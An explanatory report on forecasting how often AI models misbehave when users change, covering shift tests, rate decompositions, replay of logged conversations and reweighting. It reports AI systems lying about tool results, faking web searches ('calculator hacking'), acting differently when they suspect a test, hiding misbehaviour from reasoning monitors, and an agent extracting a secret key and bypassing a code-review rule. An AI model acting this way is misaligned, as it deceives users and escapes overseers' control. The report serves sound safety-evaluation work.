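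### Kernel tests on text embeddings

Another approach avoids training a classifier. The analyst converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A kernel, k, then gives each pair of embeddings a similarity score. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) credits Gretton and colleagues with the best-known test of this kind, which uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

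MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 × E[k(X, Y)]

Here X and X′ are random logged inputs, and Y and Y′ are random pilot inputs. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If the groups have the same distribution, the result is zero.

A crude kernel for the schools example assigns 1 to a pair of inputs on the same topic and 0 to any other pair. The average similarity is 0.38 within the logs, 0.595 within the school inputs and 0.245 between the two, so MMD² is 0.38 + 0.595 − 2 × 0.245 = 0.485. To find the p-value, the analyst shuffles the "logs" and "school" labels many times and calculates the fraction of shuffles that give an MMD² at least this large. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that shuffling works because the labels would be interchangeable if the groups didn't differ.

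With real embeddings, analysts often use a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off smoothly with distance, and commonly set its scale to the median distance between all pairs of inputs. With enough data, this kernel can distinguish any two distributions of embeddings. But if the embedding model ignores spelling, the test can't detect that pupils spell differently. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also object that the units of kernel test results are hard to interpret. A school would learn little from a value of 0.485, but would find "we can tell 77.5% of inputs apart" fairly clear.

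They compared the two approaches on text, using machine learning conference papers on different subjects. Each test set had between 138 and 394 papers. A small neural network detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of subjects. The standard kernel test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials, and a faster version did so in 24% to 97%.

### Which tests detect shifts best

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran a broader comparison on two sets of small images, altering them in known ways such as adding noise, rotating them or removing some images of one class. The most successful method used a label classifier, a network already trained to recognise what the images show. For each class, the method tested whether the network's probabilities differed between the groups, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests.

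| Method | Shifts detected with 100 target images | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label classifier's probabilities, tested separately | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kernel test on features from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier trained to tell source from target | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Chi-squared test on predicted classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |

The classifier trained to separate the groups did badly with 100 images or fewer, probably because it had to learn how the groups differ from that same small sample. The label classifier had already learned useful features from the source data. The chi-squared test also used the label classifier but lost information by keeping only the most likely label for each image.

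Of these changes, removing images of one class is the most similar to a new mix of topics, and it was among the hardest to detect. The best method detected it in only 7% of trials with 100 images and 40% with 1,000. The change in the schools example should be easier to detect, because it affects more than half the mix.

Rabanser and colleagues left language for future work, so their ranking may not hold for prompts. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) uses language-model prompts and replies. It reduces embeddings of the text to a few dimensions and uses them to correct for a shift in the material that people rate. The results support using embeddings to describe prompts but don't show which test detects a shift soonest.

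For a chat assistant, the closest equivalent to the label classifier would be a model trained on the logs to predict, from the input alone, whether the grader will flag the reply. Comparing its predictions for the two groups would focus the test on differences relevant to the behaviour. But the schools developer has only 290 flagged replies to train it on, so comparing a topic classifier's probabilities may be more practical.

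### Why passing a test is weak assurance

With enough data, a test will detect differences that don't matter. On a test set of 100,000 inputs, an accuracy of 50.3% is statistically significant. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the standard training and test images in MNIST, a widely used dataset of handwritten digits that researchers generally treat as randomly split. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. Their check for harmful shifts classed the difference between the two sets as harmless.

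With small samples, the test can miss a difference that matters. Suppose 1 in 1,000 logged requests asks for a quotation from an obscure book, and the assistant invents one half the time. These requests contribute 50 of the 145 flagged replies per 100,000. If they make up 1% of requests in schools, they will contribute 500, and the overall rate will rise by 450 per 100,000 even if nothing else changes. Yet a classifier that used only this difference to tell the two sets of inputs apart would have a balanced accuracy of at most 50.45%. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require a test set of about 76,000 inputs, so a pilot of 400 would almost certainly miss it.

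The developer can search much more effectively by listing the kinds of request that led to flagged replies in the logs and counting those in the pilot. Among 400 inputs, the expected number of requests for obscure quotations would be 0.4 if the logs' mix held and 4 if schools had the higher share. Seeing 4 would therefore be strong evidence of a change, but this method only covers risks that the logs have already revealed.

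Failing to find a difference also does not show that the groups are similar. An equivalence test, the subject of *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), reverses the usual assumption. The analyst presumes that the difference is larger than a tolerable margin until the data rules that out. The margin is hard to choose because a tiny difference in inputs can have a large effect on a rare behaviour.

To judge whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having people label the examples that the source-or-target classifier most confidently assigns to the target, then checking the system's performance on them. A developer could similarly grade the replies to the most school-like inputs first. This is a quick way to look for problems, but the share of replies graded as bad won't estimate the rate for schools because the inputs are not a random sample.

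### What counts as a normal difference

Users' requests change from week to week even without a new population, so the developer should run the same classifier on pairs of weeks from the logs before interpreting the 77.5%. If it tells two ordinary weeks apart with 55% accuracy, the schools result is well outside the normal range. If it reaches 75%, the pilot may differ from the logs only slightly more than one week differs from another. The classifier's accuracy on two random halves of the same week should be about 50%, and a higher figure would suggest a mistake in the procedure.

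Behaviour rates also vary over time. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for their behaviour categories while each GPT-5-series model was in use, leaving out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too short a period. The median variation within a model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile, however, the changes between models were larger. Extremist content, for example, rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

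OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) and made other adjustments during these periods, so changes in users' requests can't explain all of the weekly variation. Some of it is probably chance. The study used about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations from just over seven weeks, and at that volume a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about three times a week.

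A single average from the logs is therefore a poor baseline for the schools forecast. The predicted rise from 145 to 318 is a factor of 2.2. If the assistant's weekly rate already ranges from 100 to 300, a first week at 300 in schools is weak evidence that pupils differ from earlier users.

### Splitting a change in the rate

Once the developer has enough graded replies from schools, they can work out how much of the change came from the new mix and how much from conditional shift. In the hidden-age example, the homework rate doubles and the overall rate rises from 145 to 617.5. The two-part formula given at the start attributes 172.5 of the rise to the new mix and 300 to the higher homework rate.

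That formula requires overlap. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get round the requirement by comparing rates only on a shared mix, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both groups:

s(k) ∝ p_S(k) × p_T(k) / [p_S(k) + p_T(k)]

They then split the change into three parts:

R_T − R_S = Σₖ [s(k) − p_S(k)] × r_S(k) + Σₖ s(k) × [r_T(k) − r_S(k)] + Σₖ [p_T(k) − s(k)] × r_T(k)

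The middle part is the conditional shift, and the other two are effects of the mix. In the schools example, the shared mix is 24.4% coding, 46.3% homework and 29.3% personal advice.

| Part of the rise (per 100,000) | Two-part split | Cai and colleagues' split |
|---|---|---|
| New mix, at the old rates | 172.5 | 79.2 |
| Conditional shift | 300.0 | 185.1 |
| New mix, at the new rates | Not used | 208.2 |
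| Total | 472.5 | 472.5 |

Conditional shift accounts for 63% of the rise in the two-part split and 39% in the other, and both figures are arithmetically correct. The two-part split applies the higher homework rate to all the homework in schools, while the other applies it only to the homework in the shared mix and counts the rest as an effect of the mix. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between their own two mix terms can be somewhat arbitrary. To find out how far off the old rates made the forecast, the developer should use the two-part split, because its conditional-shift term of 300 is exactly the gap between the forecast of 317.5 and the outcome.

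With free text, the analyst can't list every k, so Cai and colleagues again use a classifier, this time trained to tell source inputs from target inputs. They give more weight to the source records that look most like target records, and to the target records that look most like source records. The weighted averages of the graded results estimate the two rates on the shared mix. This method needs more than a few hundred graded replies.

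Knowing the size of each part helps developers choose a remedy. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, deliberately leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method attributed much of the drop in accuracy to conditional shift. When they added education and retrained the model on the West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. In the schools example, recording age would similarly turn the whole conditional shift into a change of mix.

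In another test, they trained the model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone. Most of the drop in performance came from the kinds of people missing from the training data, so the remedy was to collect data on older people. When the training data included older people but too few of them, reweighting it raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

### How often each part dominates

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to census, traffic and taxi data for WhyShift, a collection of tests. They examined 169 pairs of source and target populations, mostly from different places, in which a model's accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Their introduction attributes the loss mainly to conditional shift in 80% of pairs, but their detailed results attribute more than half the loss to it in 87.2% of pairs.

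Conditional shift's share of the loss varied with the kind of change. It accounted for 89% when a model of Californians' incomes was applied to Puerto Rico, but only 13% when a model of public health insurance coverage was moved from 2010 to 2017 data. A 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to eight datasets and 172 pairs, and still found conditional shift the most common kind.

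These percentages don't transfer directly to chat assistants. They describe errors by models that predict facts about people from tables, and the main count includes only pairs with a large loss. They also depend on how the method divides the total, as the schools example shows. Liu and colleagues think missing columns cause much of the conditional shift in tables. They expect less of it in language tasks, where the text usually contains most of the information the model needs. A developer who sorts conversations only by topic leaves out much of that information.

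## Replaying logged conversations through a new model

Replay uses the whole text of each logged conversation, not only its topic. It keeps the logs' mix of inputs, p_S(k), and replaces the old model's behaviour rates with the new model's. It therefore helps predict behaviour with new users only to the extent that their conversations resemble the logged ones.

Most of the published evidence on replay comes from OpenAI. Williams and colleagues used replay there to forecast how three ChatGPT models would behave, then compared the forecasts with the models' behaviour in real traffic after release.

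### The procedure

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of prefixes from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Give each of these prefixes to the new model, in a test environment as close as possible to the real product, and generate one reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add anything important to the list of tracked behaviours, freeze the grader's instructions for each one, and use the share of flagged replies as the forecast.
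5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for replies by model X to prefixes from conversations with model Y. To forecast how often a behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's own traffic, they used its rate in 5.4 → 5.2, because GPT-5.2 was the model already in use.

OpenAI's standard safety tests include a much less representative sample called "Challenging Prompts", made up of real prompts that have led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 broke the company's policy on hateful content in 5.7% of its replies to these prompts, about 150 times the rate in ordinary traffic. Such prompts are useful for comparing how models handle difficult cases, but their failure rates don't measure how often users will see a failure.

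The audit can find behaviours that are missing from the old logs, because the new model writes the replies. Williams and colleagues give the example of "calculator hacking", which began with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The team later audited a replay of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have caught the problem before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

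Freezing the graders prevents the team from adjusting a definition once they know the results. It also makes some grading errors cancel out. If a grader misses half of all cases both before and after release, the forecast and the outcome will both be half the true rate, and the forecast will look just as accurate as it would with a perfect grader. The study's accuracy figures therefore measure how well two graded rates agree, and both rates could be far from the truth.

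Williams and colleagues took the outcome for GPT-5.4 from traffic between 12 and 26 March 2026, to cover the second and third weeks after release. The logged GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, about six weeks earlier. The comparison therefore includes some ordinary change in what people ask about, but users had little time to form new habits around GPT-5.4.

### What an old prefix gets wrong

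Replaying old conversations can bias predictions because users' later messages depend on the old model's replies. Suppose the old model often got physics problems wrong and pupils wrote back, "Are you sure?" In a replay, the new model would have to answer many such challenges. If it makes fewer mistakes, pupils will challenge it less often in real use, so the replay will overstate the frequency of any behaviour that challenges provoke, such as defending a wrong answer.

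Replay can also understate a behaviour that builds up over a conversation, because the new model writes only the final reply. If the model flatters a user slightly more with every turn, replay captures only the first step. The new model may also imitate its predecessor's replies from earlier in the conversation, which would make the two models look more alike than they are.

Williams and colleagues describe their method as a single-turn approximation for these reasons. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That could mean that these effects are small when one GPT-5-series model replaces another, or that the simulated turns weren't realistic enough to reproduce them. They warn that their results don't show that replay would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do, since users might then bring it quite different tasks.

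### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The team used prefixes from each model's logs to forecast how the next model would behave, which gave three sets of forecasts. Each set covered 20 behaviours. Eleven were types of disallowed content, and the rest were mostly forms of deception or poor conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts were retrospective. The team fixed the final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes.

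Before releasing a model, a developer may want to know only which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues could compare how well replay and Challenging Prompts predicted this for nine kinds of disallowed content across the three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

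Three of the prompts' six misses involved extremist content. None of the models gave an extremist reply to the prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, which counted as a miss each time. Replay has an advantage here because it did detect the changes. Without the extremism cases, replay was right 9 times out of 10 and the prompts 7 times out of 10, a small difference for so few cases. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less than 1.5×, replay was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, which is little better than guessing.

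The size of the change is harder to predict than its direction. OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5× across all three releases, and a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. Some of these behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, so a forecast that got only the rough order of magnitude right for each behaviour would also have a high correlation.

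The GPT-5.4 results show how much the accuracy varied. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing (helping with violent crime) | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
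| Emotional reliance (encouraging unhealthy dependence) | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

The rate of lying about tools (misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result) more than tripled, and replay predicted the new rate to within 5%. For calculator hacking, replay predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled. Chance can't explain this error, because in 100,000 replies the true rate of 35.2 would produce about 35 cases, while the forecast implies about two.

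Fifteen of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts were within a factor of two of the outcome, and the other five were all too low. A developer using replay to decide on a release should therefore trust a low forecast less than a high one. The method was most useful for behaviours whose rates changed a lot, but across all 20 it did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

### Environment error and prefix error

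By replaying GPT-5.4 on its own later conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's, Williams and colleagues could separate errors caused by the test environment from errors caused by the old prefixes. The total error is a product of two ratios:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the forecast divided by the outcome. The first ratio on the right is the prefix error, because only the prefixes differ between the two replays. The second ratio is the environment error.

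The two errors can offset each other, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the simulation is accurate. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 100 of every 100,000 real replies, in 50 when the replay uses the new model's own prefixes, and in 80 when it uses the old prefixes. The environment halves the rate and the old prefixes raise it by a factor of 1.6, so the forecast is wrong by a factor of only 1.25.

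In a perfect environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than about 2.5×, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the 21× error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the software that ran ChatGPT, a problem they have since corrected. Calculator hacking requires a browser tool, so a difference in how that tool was set up could have removed the opportunity for it. But lying about tools also depends on tools, and the forecast for it was almost exact, so a developer can't assume that every tool-related forecast will fail.

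OpenAI sees the environment's large share of the error as good news, because engineers can improve a test environment more easily than they can predict how inputs will change. This is less reassuring for the schools developer, because the prefix error is the part that would grow if pupils replaced the existing customers.

Judging by the figures for GPT-5.2, prefixes can matter more than this even when the product is the same. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.1's prefixes, they measured rates of 37.8 per 100,000 for sexual content and 6.2 for violent wrongdoing. They replayed GPT-5.2 again for the comparison with GPT-5.4, presumably on GPT-5.2's own prefixes, and measured 100.3 and 26.2. The real rates were 88.7 and 24.9. Unless the replay software also changed between the two runs, the new prefixes raised the measured rates by factors of 2.7 and 4.2. The difference in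 prefixes would also explain the only one of the 13 large changes whose direction replay got wrong, when it predicted that sexual content would fall with GPT-5.2 and the rate actually rose.

Using more recent prefixes may reduce this error. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to cover more seasonal variation in use, but later concluded that the latest traffic might have been better.

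A developer might also try to correct for the environment's effect on the forecast before release. They could replay the current model on its own logs, then multiply the new model's forecast by the ratio of the current model's real rate to its replayed rate. The published figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 allow a test of this on nine behaviours. The adjustment improves four forecasts, including harassment, where the error falls from 1.7× to 1.2×. It makes four others worse and leaves extremism unchanged. Replaying the current model can reveal a faulty environment, but the fault may not affect the new model to the same degree.

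### Simulating tools for coding agents

A coding agent's next step depends on what its tools return, but rebuilding every outside system as it was during the logged session is often impractical. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict, such as leaking private data.

Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, this tool simulator writes the result. They tested the approach on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

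- The original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result. This also reproduces failures such as a service outage, which matter because unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator could run commands that didn't need outside systems.
- A searchable database of tool calls and results from other sessions.
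- Read-only access to network services, to check what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the team showed a discriminator based on GPT-5.4 the same prefix with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four kinds. Random guessing would give 50%. The real endings came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, so the discriminator could have used differences between the models as well as mistakes in the tool results, but it still did no better than chance when the simulator had all four kinds of help.

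The team spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the discriminator, so the final score reflects how these two performed against each other, and a different discriminator might do better. Realistic-looking sessions could still produce the wrong behaviour rate. A more direct check is to replay GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, and OpenAI reports that the resulting misbehaviour rates were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones.

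The original session also becomes less useful as the new model's actions diverge from the old one's. If the old agent edited one file and the new agent starts by rewriting the database, the simulator has to invent more of the results. For a new group of users, the logs would also contain no sessions from their codebases or their company's services.

### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

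A model may behave better when its input looks like a test, which would make forecasts of its bad behavior too low. Replay reduces this risk because the prompts come from real users. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it to classify each as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. In six sets of conventional tests, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% as tests, largely because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

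Those figures show what GPT-5.2 could detect when asked. The team also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They found these in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, compared with 26.8% in one group of alignment tests. By this measure, replay is much closer to real use than those tests are.

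Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 wrongly classified as tests came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. Pupils' requests may therefore look like tests more often than most ChatGPT traffic. If an assistant behaves differently when it classifies a conversation as a test, it may do so with real pupils too. Replaying real homework requests would include that effect, but a forecast based on general traffic would underestimate it.

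### WildChat as a test with different users

The WildChat experiment comes closest to a test on a new population. Its mean error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× with recent ChatGPT prefixes. Williams and colleagues also used the WildChat replay to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour. The predictions were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The users, dates, product, and earlier replies all differed, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the users.

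| | Recent ChatGPT prefixes | WildChat prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Users | ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data | Visitors to a free chatbot who agreed to publication |
| Date | The months before each release | 2023–24 |
| Product | ChatGPT, including its tools | A public chat page |
| Earlier replies in the prefix | The preceding GPT-5-series model | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 |

The kind of task seems to affect how accurate the predictions are. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, describe a version of the experiment with five models and 19 behaviours. About 67% of their WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Predictions were much worse for six behaviours they associate with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. They report errors for these about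 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their mean error of 3.6× for all misalignment behaviours, and a few rates close to zero may have inflated it, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

The old prefixes could still reveal new faults. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prompts as in ChatGPT, even though the original conversations were with models from years earlier. This is encouraging for outside auditors who have only public data. Not seeing the model's reasoning may also hinder them less than expected. When Williams and colleagues hid it from their grader, the mean error for misalignment behaviours rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that was not statistically significant. But Sheahan and Carroll found that, in their larger set of models, the error roughly tripled for one behaviour, concealing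 uncertainty.

Public prompts also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of them to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the two rankings almost matched. The researchers aren't sure why, since Petri tests for much more serious behaviour, but they suggest that both methods may partly measure general quality. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models, though replacing GPT-5.4 with o3, an older OpenAI model, hardly changed the order. The agreement supports using WildChat to compare models, but the researchers did not check whether the behaviour rates they measured for other companies' models matched the rates in those models' real traffic.

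A developer with private logs could better isolate the effect of a change in users. They could take conversations from the same product and weeks, use those from one group of countries to forecast the rate in another country, and compare the forecast with the real rate there. The model and date would stay the same, so most of the error beyond the usual environment error would come from the change in users. They could also use experienced users' conversations to forecast the rate among new users, which is closer to what the schools developer needs.

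### Whether employees' tasks predict customers'

OpenAI has since used replay on a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex and replayed each one through Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour in the final turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission.

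Astra received 34 flags at level 3, or about 63 per 100,000 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, or about 135 per 100,000. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Neither received any flags at level 4. Flags at levels 1 and 2 also fell, from 19.5% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.6% for Astra. In a later comparison on 50,319 tasks, GPT-6 Sol, another model in the new series, received 42 flags at level 3, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66.

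Part of the drop for Astra may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the system card that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Astra also mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags, but that check can't remove cases where a model suspected a test without writing it down. The simulation was also less convincing than the one for GPT-5.5, since a discriminator picked Astra's replayed session as the real one 42.6% of the time.

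OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published on the day of Astra's release, cites the result to support the claim that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. The system card more cautiously describes the replay as a signal about risk inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety for customers, because internal users and customers use the model differently.

In one example from the card, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script to get around a rule that only reviewed code could go live. Both depended on access to a large company's internal systems. The agent would have fewer opportunities for this kind of overreach in a customer's small personal project, but it might have more if a customer granted broad access and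 wrote vague instructions. The rate of 63 per 100,000 is therefore a poor estimate for customers in general.

The comparison between models should transfer better than the rate, but it can also fail. Suppose the developer in the schools example replays a new model on the existing logs and finds these invented rates per 100,000:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 20 |
| Homework | 400 | 440 |
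| Personal advice | 50 | 30 |
| Overall, with the logs' mix | 145 | 107 |
| Overall, with the schools' mix | 318 | 337 |

The new model looks 26% better on the logs but would be 6% worse in schools, because it is worse at what pupils mostly ask for. Similarly, Astra's total number of flags fell, but the monitor flagged it more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Customers whose work involves many credentials might see less improvement than OpenAI's employees did, or none.

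Results for each kind of task would help customers judge which group they resemble. OpenAI may also be able to study the question directly, because it now monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers use it with tools. The monitoring system is similar to the one OpenAI uses internally.

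## Reweighting the logs to match the new population

Replay can show how often a new model behaves in a given way, but an average over replayed conversations still reflects the people who produced the logs. Reweighting corrects for this. If homework makes up 20% of the logs and 75% of use in schools, each logged homework reply counts 3.75 times. The method works the same way on recorded replies and on replies that a new model generates from logged prefixes.

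### From the rate formula to a weight

If only the mix changes, the target rate is R_T = Σₖ p_T(k) × r_S(k). Multiplying and dividing each term by p_S(k) leaves the total unchanged:

R_T = Σₖ p_S(k) × w(k) × r_S(k), where w(k) = p_T(k) / p_S(k)

The ratio w(k) is the weight. The right-hand side is an average over the logs, so the analyst can estimate it record by record. If yᵢ is 1 when the grader flagged reply i and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

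R̂_T = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) gives the general form, in which the weight is a ratio of two probability densities, called a density ratio. With this form, an analyst can weight whole prefixes without sorting them into categories.

In the schools example, the calculation looks like this:

| Kind of context | Logged replies | Flagged | Weight | Weighted replies | Weighted flags |
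|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100,000 | 100 | 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2 | 20,000 | 20 |
| Homework | 40,000 | 160 | 0.75 / 0.20 = 3.75 | 150,000 | 600 |
| Personal advice | 60,000 | 30 | 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5 | 30,000 | 15 |
| All | 200,000 | 290 | | 200,000 | 635 |

The forecast is 635 / 200,000, or 317.5 per 100,000, up from 145 per 100,000 in the logs. Homework accounts for 600 of the 635 weighted flags, so the forecast depends almost entirely on 160 flagged replies.

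### Effective sample size and standard error

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ² = 200,000² / 581,500 ≈ 68,800

Reweighting cuts the effective sample size by about two-thirds, mainly because the 100,000 coding replies now have very little weight. Statisticians call the ratio of the actual to the effective sample size, here 2.9, the design effect.

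The standard error comes from the uncertainty in each topic's rate, where n(k) is the number of logged replies on that topic:

SE = √( Σₖ p_T(k)² × r(k) × [1 − r(k)] / n(k) ) ≈ 24 per 100,000

The standard error for the original logs was 8.5. The new 95% range runs from about 271 to 364, or wider if failures tend to cluster within conversations. The effective sample size alone would give a standard error of 21, which is too low because that formula doesn't include the outcomes, and here the topic with the highest rate also has the largest weight. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns of a similar problem when analysts weight replies rather than inputs, where the variance is large if a few failures have most of the total weight.

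The expected mix is also uncertain, but estimating it from a pilot of 400 inputs would raise the standard error only from 24 to 25. Grading another 40,000 logged homework replies would cut the standard error to about 17, so it would help the developer more than collecting a larger sample of ungraded pupil inputs.

### Ways to obtain the weights

The schools calculation is an example of post-stratification, which divides the records into cells and weights each cell to its share of the target population. It suits a developer who knows every cell's share and has enough logged replies in each. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used it to estimate how common AI-written text is on the web, because the mix of sampled pages didn't match the web as a whole. The study had exact page counts for some cells and estimated the others.

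Developers can often get the shares from unlabelled usage logs. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a safety system for AI agents that operate phones. To adjust it for new users, they propose dividing each app's share of recent use by its share of the data used to set the system's risk threshold. Developers can calculate these weights without labelling the new actions as safe or harmful.

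The number of cells grows quickly as the analyst adds features. Three topics, four languages, five school years and two devices make 120 cells, so 290 flagged replies would average fewer than three per cell.

Raking needs only the total for each feature. Suppose a school expects 75% of replies to be about homework and 80% to be on computers, but doesn't know what share will be both. The analyst first scales the logs to match the homework total. Phones then make up 57% of replies rather than the expected 20%, so the analyst scales the phone and computer groups to match the expected split. This reduces homework to 71.5%, so the analyst adjusts for topic again and repeats the two steps until both totals match the school's expectations.

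| Cell | Share of logs | Share after raking | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework, phone | 12% | 16.4% | 1.4 |
| Homework, computer | 8% | 58.6% | 7.3 |
| Other, phone | 38% | 3.6% | 0.1 |
| Other, computer | 42% | 21.4% | 0.5 |

Matching the second total reduces the effective sample size from about 69,000 to 43,000. Raking also assumes that topic and device are related in schools in the same way as in the logs. If pupils used their phones only for homework, the first cell's true share would be 20%, but no one could tell this from the two totals.

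The size of this error varies. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) compared both methods on a large set of invented personal profiles. Before adjustment, D, defined earlier as half the sum of the absolute differences in cell shares, was 0.0181 between the profiles and the reference population. Raking on three features reduced it to 0.0073. Post-stratification reduced it to zero, which was possible because all 204 cells contained at least 246 profiles. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) found that raking hardly changed its average scores, but cautions that raking can't supply missing evidence about how features combine.

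The odds from a classifier that separates logged inputs from school inputs are more useful when the developer has a sample of real target inputs and wants to use their full text. Bayes' rule turns them into weights:

w(x) = [P(school | x) / P(logs | x)] × (n_S / n_T)

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of logged and school inputs in the training data. With equal numbers, an accurate classifier that sees only the topic gives homework a 79% probability of coming from schools. The odds are 0.79 / 0.21, which recovers the weight of 3.75.

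The probabilities must be accurate, not just in the right order. If the classifier gave homework a probability of 90% instead of 79%, the weight would be 9. A greeting inserted by the school's software would be worse, because the classifier could use it to separate the two groups almost perfectly, and nearly every logged record's weight would then fall towards zero.

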